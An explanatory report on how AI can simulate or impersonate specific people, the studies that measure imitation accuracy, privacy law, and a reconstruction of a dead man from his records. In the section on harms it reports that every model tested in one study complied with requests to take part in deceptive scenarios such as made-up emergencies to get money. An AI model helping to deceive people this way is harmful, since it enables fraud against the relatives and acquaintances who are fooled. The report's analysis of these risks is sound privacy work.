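# Protecting personal data from future simulation and emulation by AI

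## What it means to simulate or emulate a person

A simulation of a person is a computer model that produces what that person would probably say or do. Most simulations today start from a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict which words come next. They then add records of one person's life, such as messages, posts, interviews and recordings. People leave such records everywhere, mostly without thinking that they could be used to make a copy. Some people would welcome a copy, but others do not want one, or want a say in it. What they can do depends on privacy law, how AI models work and, in the most speculative cases, neuroscience and the philosophy of personal identity.

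The vocabulary is unsettled. Newspapers write about AI clones, politicians about digital twins, and philosophers about digital duplicates. Each term covers several things that need different inputs and call for different defences.

### Four kinds of copy

Simulations are the most common kind. *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself* (Landymore, 2026) describes a mother who gave an AI clone her personality and values so that her 15-year-old son could ask it for advice while she was away. A simulation needs a sample of what the person has said, written or chosen, but no data from their brain. Published work can be enough. *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* (Fenwick and Jurcys, 2025) describes LuFlot, a chatbot that draws on the writings of the philosopher Luciano Floridi so that students can argue with his ideas.

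A digital replica copies a person's face, voice or way of performing. One example is a fabricated video in which an actor praises a mattress the actor has never slept on. The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright Office Releases Part 1 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2024), called for a federal law because of recordings that "realistically but falsely depict an individual". The maker of a replica needs photographs, footage or a voice sample, but doesn't need to know what the person thinks, because the maker can write the script. A replica can easily be combined with a simulation, which supplies the words for the replica to speak, but each also works alone, and a law against one may not cover the other.

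Reconstructing a person from records is so far only a proposal. *Digital Immortality* (Turchin, 2018) calls it indirect mind uploading, in which people collect information about themselves now and a future superintelligent AI uses it to rebuild their minds without ever examining their brains. The Terasem movement, which runs websites for collecting this information, calls each collection a mindfile. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has kept boxes of his late father's letters in the hope of one day making a computer replica of him. Reconstruction would use the same kinds of records as simulation, but far more of them; Turchin's list includes diaries, keystroke logs, DNA and the memories of relatives. It is also much more ambitious, because it would have to produce the person rather than just the right words, and whether records could ever hold enough information for that is disputed.

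An emulation is a running copy of the processes of a mind, and its input is a brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe the usual way to get the wiring diagram. After death, technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and image them with an electron microscope. Software then traces the wiring, and people correct its mistakes. Nobody has done this to a whole human brain. The largest piece that anyone had mapped down to its synapses was about a cubic millimetre, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. In the nearest example, the startup Eon Systems has connected an emulation of a fruit fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. A human brain has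 86 billion neurons, and Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, say that mapping them is not yet possible.

Zanichelli and colleagues use a diary to show how much a simulation differs from an emulation. A language model trained on a person's diary picks up the person's style and opinions. If a user then asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none, because it runs the same machinery that stored the memory. A diary contains far less information than it would take to specify the brain of the person who wrote it, and this is also the main difficulty in reconstructing a brain from records.

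Emulation is the easiest of the four to rule out for someone worried about their data. The methods now under discussion require brain tissue, so they cannot emulate you if nobody preserves your brain, whatever you have posted.

### Resembling someone, resembling anyone, being someone

*Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) divides the question of whether a copy "is" the person into three. The first is whether the system behaves like this particular person rather than like someone else. The second is whether a judge could tell it apart from a human. The third is whether it is an individual at all, with its own course of life, things it can lose, and consequences it cannot undo.

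An AI can seem human, resemble a particular person, or be a distinct individual with something at stake, and success at one of these doesn't imply success at the others. A chatbot with an invented personality can pass for human in a short text conversation while resembling nobody in particular. A model can reproduce a named person's questionnaire answers and still have nothing at stake from one day to the next. An AI could also conceivably be an unmistakable individual that resembles neither its original nor a typical human. Passing the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from a human by text, is therefore weak evidence that a machine can pass for a particular person.

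Brunet also proposes a score for resemblance. A judge talks to the original and to the copy and has to say which is which. If the judge is right a fraction *a* of the time, the copy scores 1 − |2*a* − 1|. A judge who can only guess (*a* = 0.5) gives the copy a 1, and one who is right three times in four gives it 0.5. A judge who is always right or always wrong gives it 0, since anyone who reliably picks the wrong one can tell them apart. The score depends on the judge and the length of the test as much as on the system, so a stranger with five minutes and a spouse with six months will give the same copy very different scores.

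People who simulate someone need different things from the simulation, and this matters for protecting personal data. A fraudster has to fool a bank clerk for a few minutes. A grieving son who simulates a parent is the hardest kind of person to convince, though he may be willing to overlook many flaws. An insurer that wants to predict a customer's behavior doesn't have to convince anyone, so it can use a model that writes nothing like the customer.

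### How a language model imitates someone

A language model continues text, so when given a conversation it produces a likely next line. To make that line sound like a particular person, the maker gives the model that person's records. The maker can do this in three ways. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) used two of them in *Who are you?* to build an impersonator of their lead author.

The simplest way to make a model imitate a person is to put records about them in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. The team put in a 2,400-word autobiography, the results of a personality test and a description of the author's writing habits. The second way is retrieval. The author's archive held 434,085 messages from 2013 to 2024, far too many to include each time, so the system split them into short passages. Whenever someone wrote in the chat, it added the 50 passages closest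 in meaning to the prompt. Each call to the model cost about four cents. The third way, which the team did not use, is further training on the records, often called fine-tuning. The maker has the model predict the person's own messages and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the model, until the predictions improve.

The third way, further training, makes an imitation harder to stop. With a prompt or retrieval, the records stay in a separate file, and deleting every copy of that file removes the material the imitation depends on. Further training also changes the model's weights, and no one can simply find the records there and delete them. Famous people already face a version of this problem, because a general-purpose model has usually been trained on a lot of text by and about them before anyone sets out to imitate them.

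### Who might make a copy

When people imagine who would simulate a person, they tend to think first of relatives. CBS News reported in *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* that startups now use emails, photos and voice recordings to build simulations of the dead for family and friends. A chatbot or avatar of this kind is called a deadbot.

Chatbots with a memory feature build up a detailed profile of each user from what the user tells them. Researchers quoted in *AI Chatbots Are Building an 'Algorithmic Self-Portrait' of You* (Yildirim, 2026) call this profile an algorithmic self-portrait. It becomes a simulation when somebody uses it to predict what the person would do. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "shadow twin" for a model of someone's mind that others build without the person's knowledge or meaningful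 consent. In its hypothetical cases, an insurer simulates whether a patient will keep to a treatment, an employer simulates burnout or interest in a union, and a campaign tests ways to persuade someone. Such cases are easy to imagine because much of the data they would require is already in institutional databases and platform logs.

A fraudster would need few technical resources to simulate someone. Wellyanto and colleagues trained no model and used no special hardware, and they conclude that a motivated individual could do the engineering. They warn of phishing and identity theft but report no actual cases. However, their target helped by providing the autobiography and personality test, which a thief would have to guess at or do without.

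States hold tax, health and police records. Bonagiri and colleagues imagine policymakers running simulations of the public to forecast compliance, protest or votes. The last maker, Turchin's superintelligent AI, does not exist yet. It might act for others, such as a descendant who wants to meet a great-grandmother, or for purposes of its own that nobody can now predict.

Data protection law divides these makers differently. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data means any information about an identified or identifiable living person, including private messages and passport numbers. Most of the legal duties fall on the controller, who decides why and how to use the data. An insurer with a shadow twin is a controller. A daughter who feeds her father's texts to a chatbot at home probably falls outside the Regulation, under an exemption for purely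 personal or household activity. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that this exemption means only that the law doesn't address such use, not that it permits it. Their lead author's archive also contained messages exchanged with 2,949 other people, none of whom had explicitly agreed to their messages being used this way.

### Why a person might object

The most obvious objection to simulating a person is impersonation, because other people take the copy's words for the person's. This can cause problems even when the person consented to the copy. Bonagiri et al. describe a designer, Maya, whose AI double answers her coworkers and commits her to deadlines she would have questioned.

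A model of a person can be used to manipulate them even if nobody else sees its output. Someone with a good model of you can try a hundred messages on it and send you the one that worked. A therapist could use the same model to avoid a message that would shame a patient, so whether the model is objectionable depends on who holds it and why. Bonagiri and colleagues argue that a more accurate model may be more dangerous in the wrong hands. But a bad copy doesn't guarantee safety, because inaccurate models cause a different kind of harm. For example, a model may correctly predict that a patient will miss appointments but attribute this to low motivation when the real cause is the bus service.

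The British MP Chi Onwurah, who in September 2026 proposed a ban on digital twins made without explicit consent, complains in the briefing *Personal Data (Digital Twin)* that technology companies model people from up to millions of data points, target advertising at them and earn large revenues from it. For some, the lack of consent is enough to make the practice wrong. Fenwick and Jurcys would treat unauthorized duplication as a form of identity theft, though Jurcys co-founded a personal data company and so has a business interest in the issue.

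Relatives of a dead person may make a deadbot of them, but a deadbot can also harm relatives. One sibling may find comfort in a deadbot of their mother, while another cannot bear knowing that it exists.

One objection to copying a person is that the copy itself might be able to suffer. The other objections hold even if the copy has no inner life. Brunet leaves the question of consciousness aside, but still thinks that a copy with real stakes and no way to reset them would be, within its limits, an individual, and that switching it off would be a genuine ending.

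### Records last and methods improve

People decide what to write down or share based on the methods they know for using that information. The oldest messages in the Illinois archive date from 2013, when no chatbot could have used them to produce a passable imitation, and the friends on the other end had no reason to consider that possibility. About a decade later, the same messages were used in an AI impersonator. Asking for consent afterwards is a poor remedy because, as Wellyanto and colleagues note, it cannot cover decade-old archives and people who have since dropped out of contact.

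Turchin's readers deliberately use the same gap, storing records for a machine that nobody has built. Turchin observes that information survives as long as people copy it faster than it decays. This makes it hard for someone to erase their records, since a single surviving copy is enough to preserve them.

The passage of time gives some protection, because people change and a model built from old records becomes outdated, which makes it less useful to an advertiser. It gives less protection against a relative who wants the person back as they were, or a future AI interested in the dead.

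Once released, a finished copy also can't be taken back. The Illinois team destroyed the processed messages and the search index when the study closed, and the underlying model has been withdrawn, so nobody, including the team, can run that impersonator again. This was possible because the team held every piece of it and wanted it gone. Once a maker posts a simulation for download, or a voice clone circulates, no one controls all the copies.

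### What a protection has to answer

A promise to protect your data therefore means little unless it specifies whom the data is protected from. A statute can bind an insurer, but it may not apply to a daughter at home and will not deter a fraudster abroad, and nobody knows what, if anything, would bind a superintelligent AI. The promise also has to specify which data and which uses it covers. Deleting your own account leaves the copies on your correspondents' phones, and consent to the processing of data, as Bonagiri and colleagues stress, is not consent to being simulated from it. How long the protection must last also depends on who would make the simulation. A few years may be enough against an advertiser, but protection against reconstruction would have to outlast the person and probably the company that promised it.

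The hardest question is how anyone would know that a protection had failed. Fake videos tend to surface because their makers want people to see them. A shadow twin on an insurer's server usually stays hidden, as does a folder of old messages that someone is keeping until a better model is available.

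## How well today's AI imitates a specific person

Researchers test imitation in two main ways. Some give a model one person's records, ask it questions the person has also answered, and count how often the answers match. Others have the model write messages as the person and ask judges to distinguish them from the person's own. The results can differ a lot because copying someone's opinions and copying the way they text are separate problems.

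### Predicting a person's answers

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 American adults. They have since redone the study with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model from Anthropic. An AI interviewer talked with each participant for about two hours about their life story and views on society, producing around 6,500 words of transcript per person. Participants also filled in the General Social Survey, a questionnaire widely used in social science to study American attitudes, and a standard test of the "Big Five" personality traits. They also played five economic games for real money, deciding, for example, how much to share with another player.

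To simulate someone, the researchers put the person's records in the prompt and told the model to imitate that person. The prompt never contained the answer the model had to predict, and the researchers dropped survey questions that overlapped too closely with the interview.

When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. This retest agreement is the usual yardstick for a simulation, because people aren't consistent enough for 100% to be a reasonable target. A simulation that matched it would predict a person's answers about as well as a second set of that person's own answers does. A simulation could score higher, because people also make slips in the second round.

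| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Personality (correlation) | Economic games (average error, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for everyone | 59.3% | – | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Surveys | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Interview and surveys, with further training | 75.2% | 0.84 | 0.24 |
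| Participants' own retest | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

On the survey, the interview raised the model's score nine points above what it got from demographics such as age, gender and race. Adding the other survey answers brought the gain to about twelve. A paragraph that participants had written about themselves added nothing (59.7%). A smaller model, which the researchers had trained further on other participants' records and answers, did best at 75.2%. With the same training but only demographics, it reached 62.2%, so most of its advantage came from the personal records. A conventional statistical method that learned from other participants' answers to the same questions got 72.6% from demographics and survey answers, so a language model isn't essential.

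Some of this accuracy comes from looking up answers and some from inferring them. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. This matters when deciding what to share, because AI can infer facts that a record never mentions.

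The results for personality were similar, although the correlations in the table make the weakest method, demographics, look better than it was. By average error, predictions from demographics were no better than guessing the sample's mean score for everybody. Predictions from the full records closed about half the gap between the demographic predictions and the participants' own consistency.

In the economic games, personal records didn't help. The prompted simulations did about as well as guessing the average choice for each game, and those given survey records tracked individual players slightly worse than those given only demographics. The further-trained model had a lower error, but mostly because it gave nearly everyone the same answer. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people see themselves but not what they do when money or reputation is at stake. The simulated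 players also chose the option that would earn the most more often than real people do.

### What a score of 92% means

Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives 92%, but this overstates how accurately AI can copy a specific person. A program that ignored the individual and always gave the most common answer would be right 59.3% of the time, which is 75% on the same scale (59.3 divided by 79.5). Only the 25 points above that show how well a simulation captures the individual.

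A better measure is how much of the gap between the demographics score (60.4) and retest agreement (79.5) the records close. The gap is 19.1 points, and the interview and surveys together close 12.4 of them (72.8 − 60.4), or about 65%. The interview alone closes 47%, and the further-trained model closes 77%. These gains are large, but the result is still far from a complete copy of a person, even on a questionnaire.

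Park and colleagues also checked whether their simulations resembled the participants or a generic American. For 200 participants, they ran a simulation with no personal information. The demographic simulation agreed with this generic one 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. With the interview and surveys, agreement with the generic simulation fell to 64% and agreement with the person rose to 73%.

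### Separating a person from the average

Individual fidelity is how well a simulation predicts the ways one person differs from the average. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, argue that researchers have mostly failed to measure it. Of 52 papers they reviewed that used simulated answers, only six compared them with each participant's own answers across several questions, and all six used measures on which a simulation can score well by predicting the same answers for everyone.

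Their alternative is to split each answer into parts. In an invented example, three people rate the statement "My city should build more cycle lanes" from 0 to 100, then rate it again a month later.

| Person | First answer | Second answer | First deviation | Second deviation | Stable part | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 80 | +30 | +20 | +25 | +5, then −5 |
| Ben | 60 | 70 | 0 | +10 | +5 | −5, then +5 |
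| Cleo | 30 | 30 | −30 | −30 | −30 | 0 both times |
| Average | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average answer to a question, 60 here, is its item mean. A person's deviation is their answer minus that mean. Ana's answer is 30 points above the mean the first time and 20 the second time. The part of her deviation that persists, which we can estimate as +25, reflects something lasting about her. The rest is noise, such as a passing mood or a careless click, and no simulation could predict it.

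A program that answered 60 for everybody would miss by 30, 0 and 30 points. Its average error would be 20, so it would score 80 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 100, although it has no information about Ana, Ben or Cleo. Ahn and colleagues therefore score only the deviations from the average, so a program that always guesses the average scores zero. They correlate the predicted deviations with the real ones and square the result, which gives the share of the variation between people that the predictions can explain.

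Ahn and colleagues applied the method to *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to about 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and other subjects. The last of four rounds repeated some of the questions, so the stable part of people's deviations can be separated from the noise. The stable part made up 61.2% of the variation in those deviations. The simulations, which used an older and smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, explained 5.28% of the variation, or about 9% of the stable part. On ordinary accuracy they scored 72.7, while guessing the average answer scored 75.6. Guessing the average also beat the simulations in the three other datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined.

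The simulations mostly missed people's reactions to individual questions, which accounted for 54.8 of the 61.2 points. The other 6.4 came from some people's general tendency to give higher ratings to almost everything. Reactions to individual questions can be like one person's liking for jazz and dislike of cilantro, which a description of their personality does little to predict.

Policy questions were an exception. On ten questions about the participants' own support for various policies, the simulations recovered 13.4 points of this question-specific variation. On 29 questions outside the policy task, they recovered 0.4 points, although differences between people were about equally stable on both sets. The records included each person's party and political ideology, which bear directly on policy, but much less that would bear on, say, how someone weighs money already spent.

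Ahn and colleagues can't tell from this whether the records lacked the relevant information or the model failed to use it. The records contained at least some of it, because a simple statistical model that could learn from other participants' answers to the same question used them to explain 15.35% of the variation. The comparison is unequal, since the language model was given nobody's answers to that question, but it suggests that an organisation with data on thousands of people can learn more from one person's records than someone who holds only those records.

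### New questions are harder

The participants in these tests had already answered related questions. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) ran a more demanding test by asking about something new. The researchers invited people from the same group of 2,058 to take part in 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes that ranged from attitudes towards hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation. Each simulation used the person's earlier answers.

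For each outcome, Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between the simulated and real answers across participants. With participants' full records, the average was 0.197, which they compare to the correlation between height and intelligence. This means the simulations accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. The average was 0.145 with demographics alone and 0.080 with no personal information. Accuracy was 0.748 with the full records and 0.746 with demographics, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Random answers scored 0.629. The extra answers in the full records took each participant more than two hours to give, but they improved the correlation only a little and accuracy hardly at all.

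This seems to contradict Park and colleagues' result, but only part of the difference comes from the choice of score. A simulation can score well on accuracy by knowing what most people say, which doesn't help its correlation within a question. Yet Park and colleagues' best prompted simulation also beat the most common answer by 13.5 points, while the simulations in *Item-Mean Surrogates* lost that kind of comparison. On survey questions with ordered answers, its predictions correlated at 0.64 with participants' real answers, compared with 0.76 between the participants' own two rounds of answers. (The method behind these two figures tends to give higher numbers than an ordinary correlation.) A current model with rich records can therefore tell people apart, at least on attitudes.

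Better models may account for some of the difference, but probably not most of it. On the data from the 19 new studies, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro explained no more of the variation than the older GPT-4.1. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) ran several newer models on the Twin-2K-500 questions, and most correlations for individual questions were still below 0.30.

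Whether the records cover the subject of the question seems to matter more. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey not designed for building simulations. They predicted 500 people's answers to 183 of its questions from their other answers and reached a correlation of 0.590, three times that of Peng and colleagues. The records and the predicted questions came from the same survey. Park and colleagues' survey questions on politics, religion and family likewise cover many of the same subjects as their interviews. Their economic games don't, and there the simulations did no better than the average, as one would expect from *Item-Mean Surrogates*.

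The studies therefore agree more than their headlines suggest. Today's models can predict a good deal about what someone thinks on subjects that the person's records touch on, but very little about how that person will react to something unfamiliar, so no single percentage can describe both abilities.

### Imitating a person in conversation

Questionnaires leave out most of what friends recognise in a person, so Wellyanto and colleagues designed the Personal Imitation Game to test it. A judge chats with two hidden players for up to ten minutes about a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. One player, the target, is someone the judge knows, and the other pretends to be them. The judge then picks the real one. The rules forbid easy checks such as "What did I give you for your birthday?"

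The researchers first ran the game with only people, in groups whose members knew each other well. Judges picked the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, barely better than chance. Ten minutes of text about an elephant may not contain enough clues to identify someone, so an AI's success at the same game may be weak evidence that it imitates a person well.

They then tested the AI impersonator of their lead author, with its ten years of messages. The judges had known the author for 2 to 13 years, and the researchers did not tell them beforehand that an AI was involved. In the first test, the AI competed against one of the author's friends, who was also pretending to be the author. Judges chose the AI in 7 of 10 rounds. In the second, it competed against the author himself, and judges chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds.

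Neither result differs reliably from chance. Ten tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 about 34% of the time, and twenty tosses give one at least as uneven as 13 to 7 about 26% of the time. But the results don't show that the judges were guessing. The second is compatible with judges who would recognise the author anywhere from 43% to 82% of the time in the long run, so the imitation could have been excellent or poor. The same 65% over a hundred rounds would have been clear evidence that friends could tell the difference. The author also had to keep two chats going at once, which may have made his own replies less convincing.

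The judges' comments afterwards are more informative than the score. The AI had picked up the author's style but overdid it, using too many emojis and writing "Yo bruh" three times in the same format. It was also too agreeable. One judge insulted it and became suspicious when it didn't push back, because the author would have. It also rarely used the information it had. When the author mentioned New Orleans, where he and one judge had been to a bachelor party, the AI ignored the remark. Still, when the researchers asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, only 6 of the 20 participants said they had suspected it.

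In a larger experiment, *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), 114 participants chatted for three minutes with either a person they knew or an AI imitation of that person, and then said which they thought it was. The AI models imitated twelve people. The most successful imitation, which combined further training on the person's messages with a searchable summary of their life, passed as the real person in 44% of conversations. The best model that relied on prompting alone passed in 25%. The real people passed in only 71%, so participants who were on the lookout for an AI mistook their own acquaintances for one almost three times in ten.

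The best imitator was a small, freely downloadable model with 8 billion weights. After training on 500 examples from a person's messages, it already did about as well as the best prompted model. Shi and colleagues put the computing cost at under five dollars.

How hard someone is to imitate also depends on who is judging. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked people to rank several replies to the same message by how likely they were to come from a particular volunteer. One reply was the volunteer's own, and the others came from AI systems that drew on more than ten years of the volunteer's private messages. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real reply first more often than any of the imitations. Five strangers who had read only a short profile preferred one AI system's replies to the real ones. Strangers can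 judge whether a reply sounds human and fits the profile, but not whether it sounds like this volunteer. The study had only one volunteer and twelve judges, so the size of the gap between friends and strangers is uncertain, but its direction is not surprising.

When software replaces human judges, the results depend on the task. In *TwinVoice*, Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) showed models a person's earlier posts or chats and had them pick that person's real reply out of four. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 76% of the time, against 25% for guessing. When models wrote the reply themselves, another model matched replies from the best one, GPT-5, to the right person only 48.5% of the time. On a smaller set of the multiple-choice questions, a majority vote of human readers was right 66% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5. The models were best at a person's vocabulary and opinions and worst at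 their tone and at recalling facts from earlier conversations.

Imitating a writer from only a few samples is even harder. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six models three product reviews by one author and asked for a new review in the same style. They did this for 100 authors chosen for their consistent style, and used authorship software to test whether each result could pass as the author's. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, and the other five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.2, succeeded 0 to 2.5% of the time. Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With the simpler prompt, 743 of its sentences were identical to ones in the samples, while the authors' own reviews shared only 58 with each other. Gemini kept copying sentences even when it was told not to.

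That doesn't prove authorship software offers good protection. A person reading a text message doesn't run it through such software, and Gupta and Ishihara cite a study in which more elaborate attacks got past authorship checks up to 78% of the time.

The conversation tests also understate the threat because they used older models. Wellyanto and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which has since been withdrawn, and the best imitations in both *IMPersona* and *Individual Turing Test* came from small models from 2024. Much stronger models are available now, so the results are best read as a minimum for what somebody could build today. Nobody can say how much higher current models would score without running the tests again.

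### Which records help most

The subject of a record matters more than its length for predicting opinions. When Zhang and Ma predicted personality scores, the answers most relevant to those traits did nearly as well as a person's entire survey history. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, predicted whether people would buy particular products at a given price. Replacing a transcript of hundreds of answers with seven answers about spending habits and taste in brands, along with a rule for using them, raised accuracy from about 57% to 62% in one round of the survey and from 56% to 63% in another. Both results are still far below 85%, the share of purchase decisions that people repeated when they saw the questions again, and the test covered only 30 people.

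In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026), Ye, Deng and Candogan also examined which parts of a survey history are useful. They sorted each person's answers into background, ways of making decisions, and preferences and priorities. Adding the preferences and priorities improved accuracy by more than a point, mostly on purchases. Adding the ways of making decisions did not detectably improve accuracy overall.

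More records improve the imitation, but with diminishing returns. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, their AI still predicted 67.1% of survey answers correctly, compared to 69.4% with the whole interview and 60.4% with demographics. A fifth of the interview therefore gave about three quarters of the improvement over demographics. Kinzinger and Hartmann ranked survey questions by how much the answers vary between people, and found that the quarter with the least variation added little. For the volunteer in *Individual Turing Test*, adding older messages improved the imitation up to about eight years back. Beyond that, performance levelled off and then fell slightly, perhaps because the volunteer had changed since writing the oldest messages.

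Imitating someone in conversation requires different material from predicting their opinions. In Park and colleagues' study, replacing the interviews with bullet-point summaries lowered accuracy by less than a point, so the participants' way of speaking contributed little to predicting their opinions. But it is essential to an imitation meant to fool a friend. Guo and colleagues found that further training on someone's messages mainly improved the style of everyday chat, while looking up old messages mainly improved answers about opinions and preferences. When they asked about favourite films, for example, the system that looked up old messages named *The Lord of the Rings*, but its phrasing was less distinctive. The best imitations used both methods.

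Private messages are unusually useful to an impersonator because they reveal a person's style, facts about them, and how they talk to particular people. Survey answers or purchase records are much less useful for impersonation, though a marketer may find them just as useful as messages.

### Harms that need only a weak copy

Some uses of a simulation, most clearly fraud, don't require it to resemble the person closely. Even a poor imitation that fails with 56% of wary acquaintances can work for a fraudster who sends it to ten relatives and needs only one of them to believe it. Real victims are also easier to fool than participants in an experiment, because people usually assume that whoever writes to them is who they claim to be. Shi and colleagues report that every model they tested complied when asked to take part in deceptive scenarios, including made-up emergencies to get money.

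Fake statements aimed at the public need even less resemblance to the real person's writing. Most people who see a fake post attributed to a local politician or teacher have never exchanged a message with that person, just as the strangers who preferred the AI's replies hadn't.

A marketer or political campaign can also benefit from weak predictions, because it can message a million people without needing to be right about any particular one. Purchase predictions that were right 62% of the time would be useless for describing one customer, but a small improvement over the average can be worth a lot of money across a large customer base.

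An inaccurate simulation is itself a danger when an organisation uses it to make decisions about someone. With too little relevant information, a simulation tends towards the average person or a demographic stereotype. Peng and colleagues found that simulations based on full records were barely more accurate than those based on demographics alone. An employer who used such a system to predict an applicant's behaviour might in effect be judging the applicant by age, education and income, and the applicant would have no easy way to tell.

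Other uses need a much closer copy. Deceiving a spouse for months would take a consistent memory and the right reactions to surprises, and both were weak points in these tests. Making medical or financial choices on someone's behalf would require predicting their decisions in situations they have never faced, and on new questions the simulations explained about 4% of the differences between people.

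## Whether future AI could rebuild a mind from records

A mind rebuilt from records would have to remember the person's life and respond to new situations as the person would have. Whether anyone could build one depends on how much of the person's mind the records capture and how much of the rest an AI could infer from what people are generally like.

### The case for reconstruction

Turchin concedes that records can't specify a brain. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons, and describing them all would take roughly 10¹⁶ bytes. Everything a person expresses through speech and movement in 70 years comes to about 2 × 10¹² bytes, one five-thousandth as much.

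He answers that rebuilding a person doesn't require the brain's wiring. People lose neurons and forget most of what happens to them without turning into someone else, so he treats the personality as a program and the brain as what runs it. He estimates a person's conscious memory at about a gigabyte, based on experiments on how much people remember. Much of that is useless or common to everybody, and he guesses that the essential part would fit into 10 megabytes, or about 10,000 pages. A determined person could dictate that much in 100 days.

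The order of collection matters because some facts predict much more than others. Sleeping eight hours last night helps predict how long you will sleep tomorrow night, while opening a spam email at 12:11 predicts almost nothing. A fact should also distinguish you from other people, unlike having two eyes, and it should matter to you or your friends. Setting an alarm for 12:01 rather than 12:02 is predictive and unusual, but you and your friends wouldn't care if a copy of you lacked that habit.

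Turchin thinks each good fact about a person narrows the set of possible minds. If every fact halved the number of candidates, 33 facts would single out one of the eight billion people now alive. A future AI would fill in the rest of the mind from its knowledge of how habits, memories and feelings usually go together. *Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) reports a modest example of this, in which one language model already knew so much about Soviet life, including the names of Turchin's university professors, that it needed less explanation.

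Turchin and Sitelew use "sideloading" to mean building a model of a living person, who can then correct it. The person writes down the main facts about themselves, reads the model's answers and adds facts or rules until the answers sound right. After about a month's work, Turchin rated his own model at 70% for facts, 20% for style and personality (which he calls "vibe") and near zero for original ideas. The judges were Turchin and two friends. He and Sitelew see such a model as a starting point for a future AI, which could test a more detailed reconstruction against it.

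Turchin sets two standards for how closely a reconstruction must match the original person. The strict one allows no more difference than a night's sleep makes, which he translates as matching 99.9% of the person's behaviour. The milder one allows as much loss as forgetting the past year, as long as the copy still knows who it is and its friends recognise it. He thinks a reconstruction from records could meet only the milder standard.

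### The Igor Kiriluk model

In 2026 Turchin tried this on a dead friend, Igor Kiriluk, a Russian computational scientist and transhumanist who died of a cardiac arrest in September 2022, aged 47. In January 2026 Kiriluk's closest friend, Sergey Kamenev, dreamed that a model of Kiriluk had called to suggest celebrating his birthday. Turchin had wanted to model a dead person for some time, so he took the dream as a signal and started work.

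He had about 2,000 pages of Kiriluk's private communications and 1,300 pages of scientific publications. Kiriluk's mother added memories, recordings and photos. The mindfile was about 4,000 pages, or 3 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Kiriluk had never kept a diary, and only two long videos of him exist.

Kiriluk's mother gave her permission, and Turchin regards her as the owner of her son's digital rights. In place of Kiriluk's own permission, Turchin relies on a guess that Kiriluk would have agreed. That guess is more likely to be right than it would be for most people, because Kiriluk spent almost twenty years in the transhumanist movement and his brain is in cryonic storage.

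The coding agent Claude Code built most of the system. For each full reply, the system goes through about 25 steps. Some load its memory of earlier conversations, a list of established facts and the relevant parts of the mindfile. Others produce a mood, background thoughts, bodily sensations and a location in a virtual garden. Claude then plans the reply, Google's Gemini writes it and Claude edits the draft. When Claude worked alone, its writing was too clean to sound like Kiriluk, while Gemini drifted out of character without Claude. About every half hour, the system also prompts itself to decide what to do next. It costs a little over $100 a month to run.

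Kiriluk had diabetes and varicose veins, so the model's messages sometimes include complaints about its blood sugar or itching legs. These may sound like Kiriluk's complaints, but the program picks them by a weighted random draw, whereas Kiriluk's came from illness. Once diabetes has come up, it can't come up again for 25 messages.

Memory has been the main problem. When someone told an early version that one of Kiriluk's articles had come out months earlier, it acknowledged this but kept saying that it should finish the article. The system now keeps a file of corrected facts that overrides the mindfile, and it gives extra weight to what six trusted people say. It still forgets things and gets stuck in loops about Kiriluk's unfinished PhD, and someone has to correct its errors every day.

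After 22 days, the model had 1.8 megabytes of memories from its own conversations, alongside a mindfile of 4.2 megabytes. About 30% of its material therefore dated from after Kiriluk's death. That share will grow as the program stores more of its conversations with visitors.

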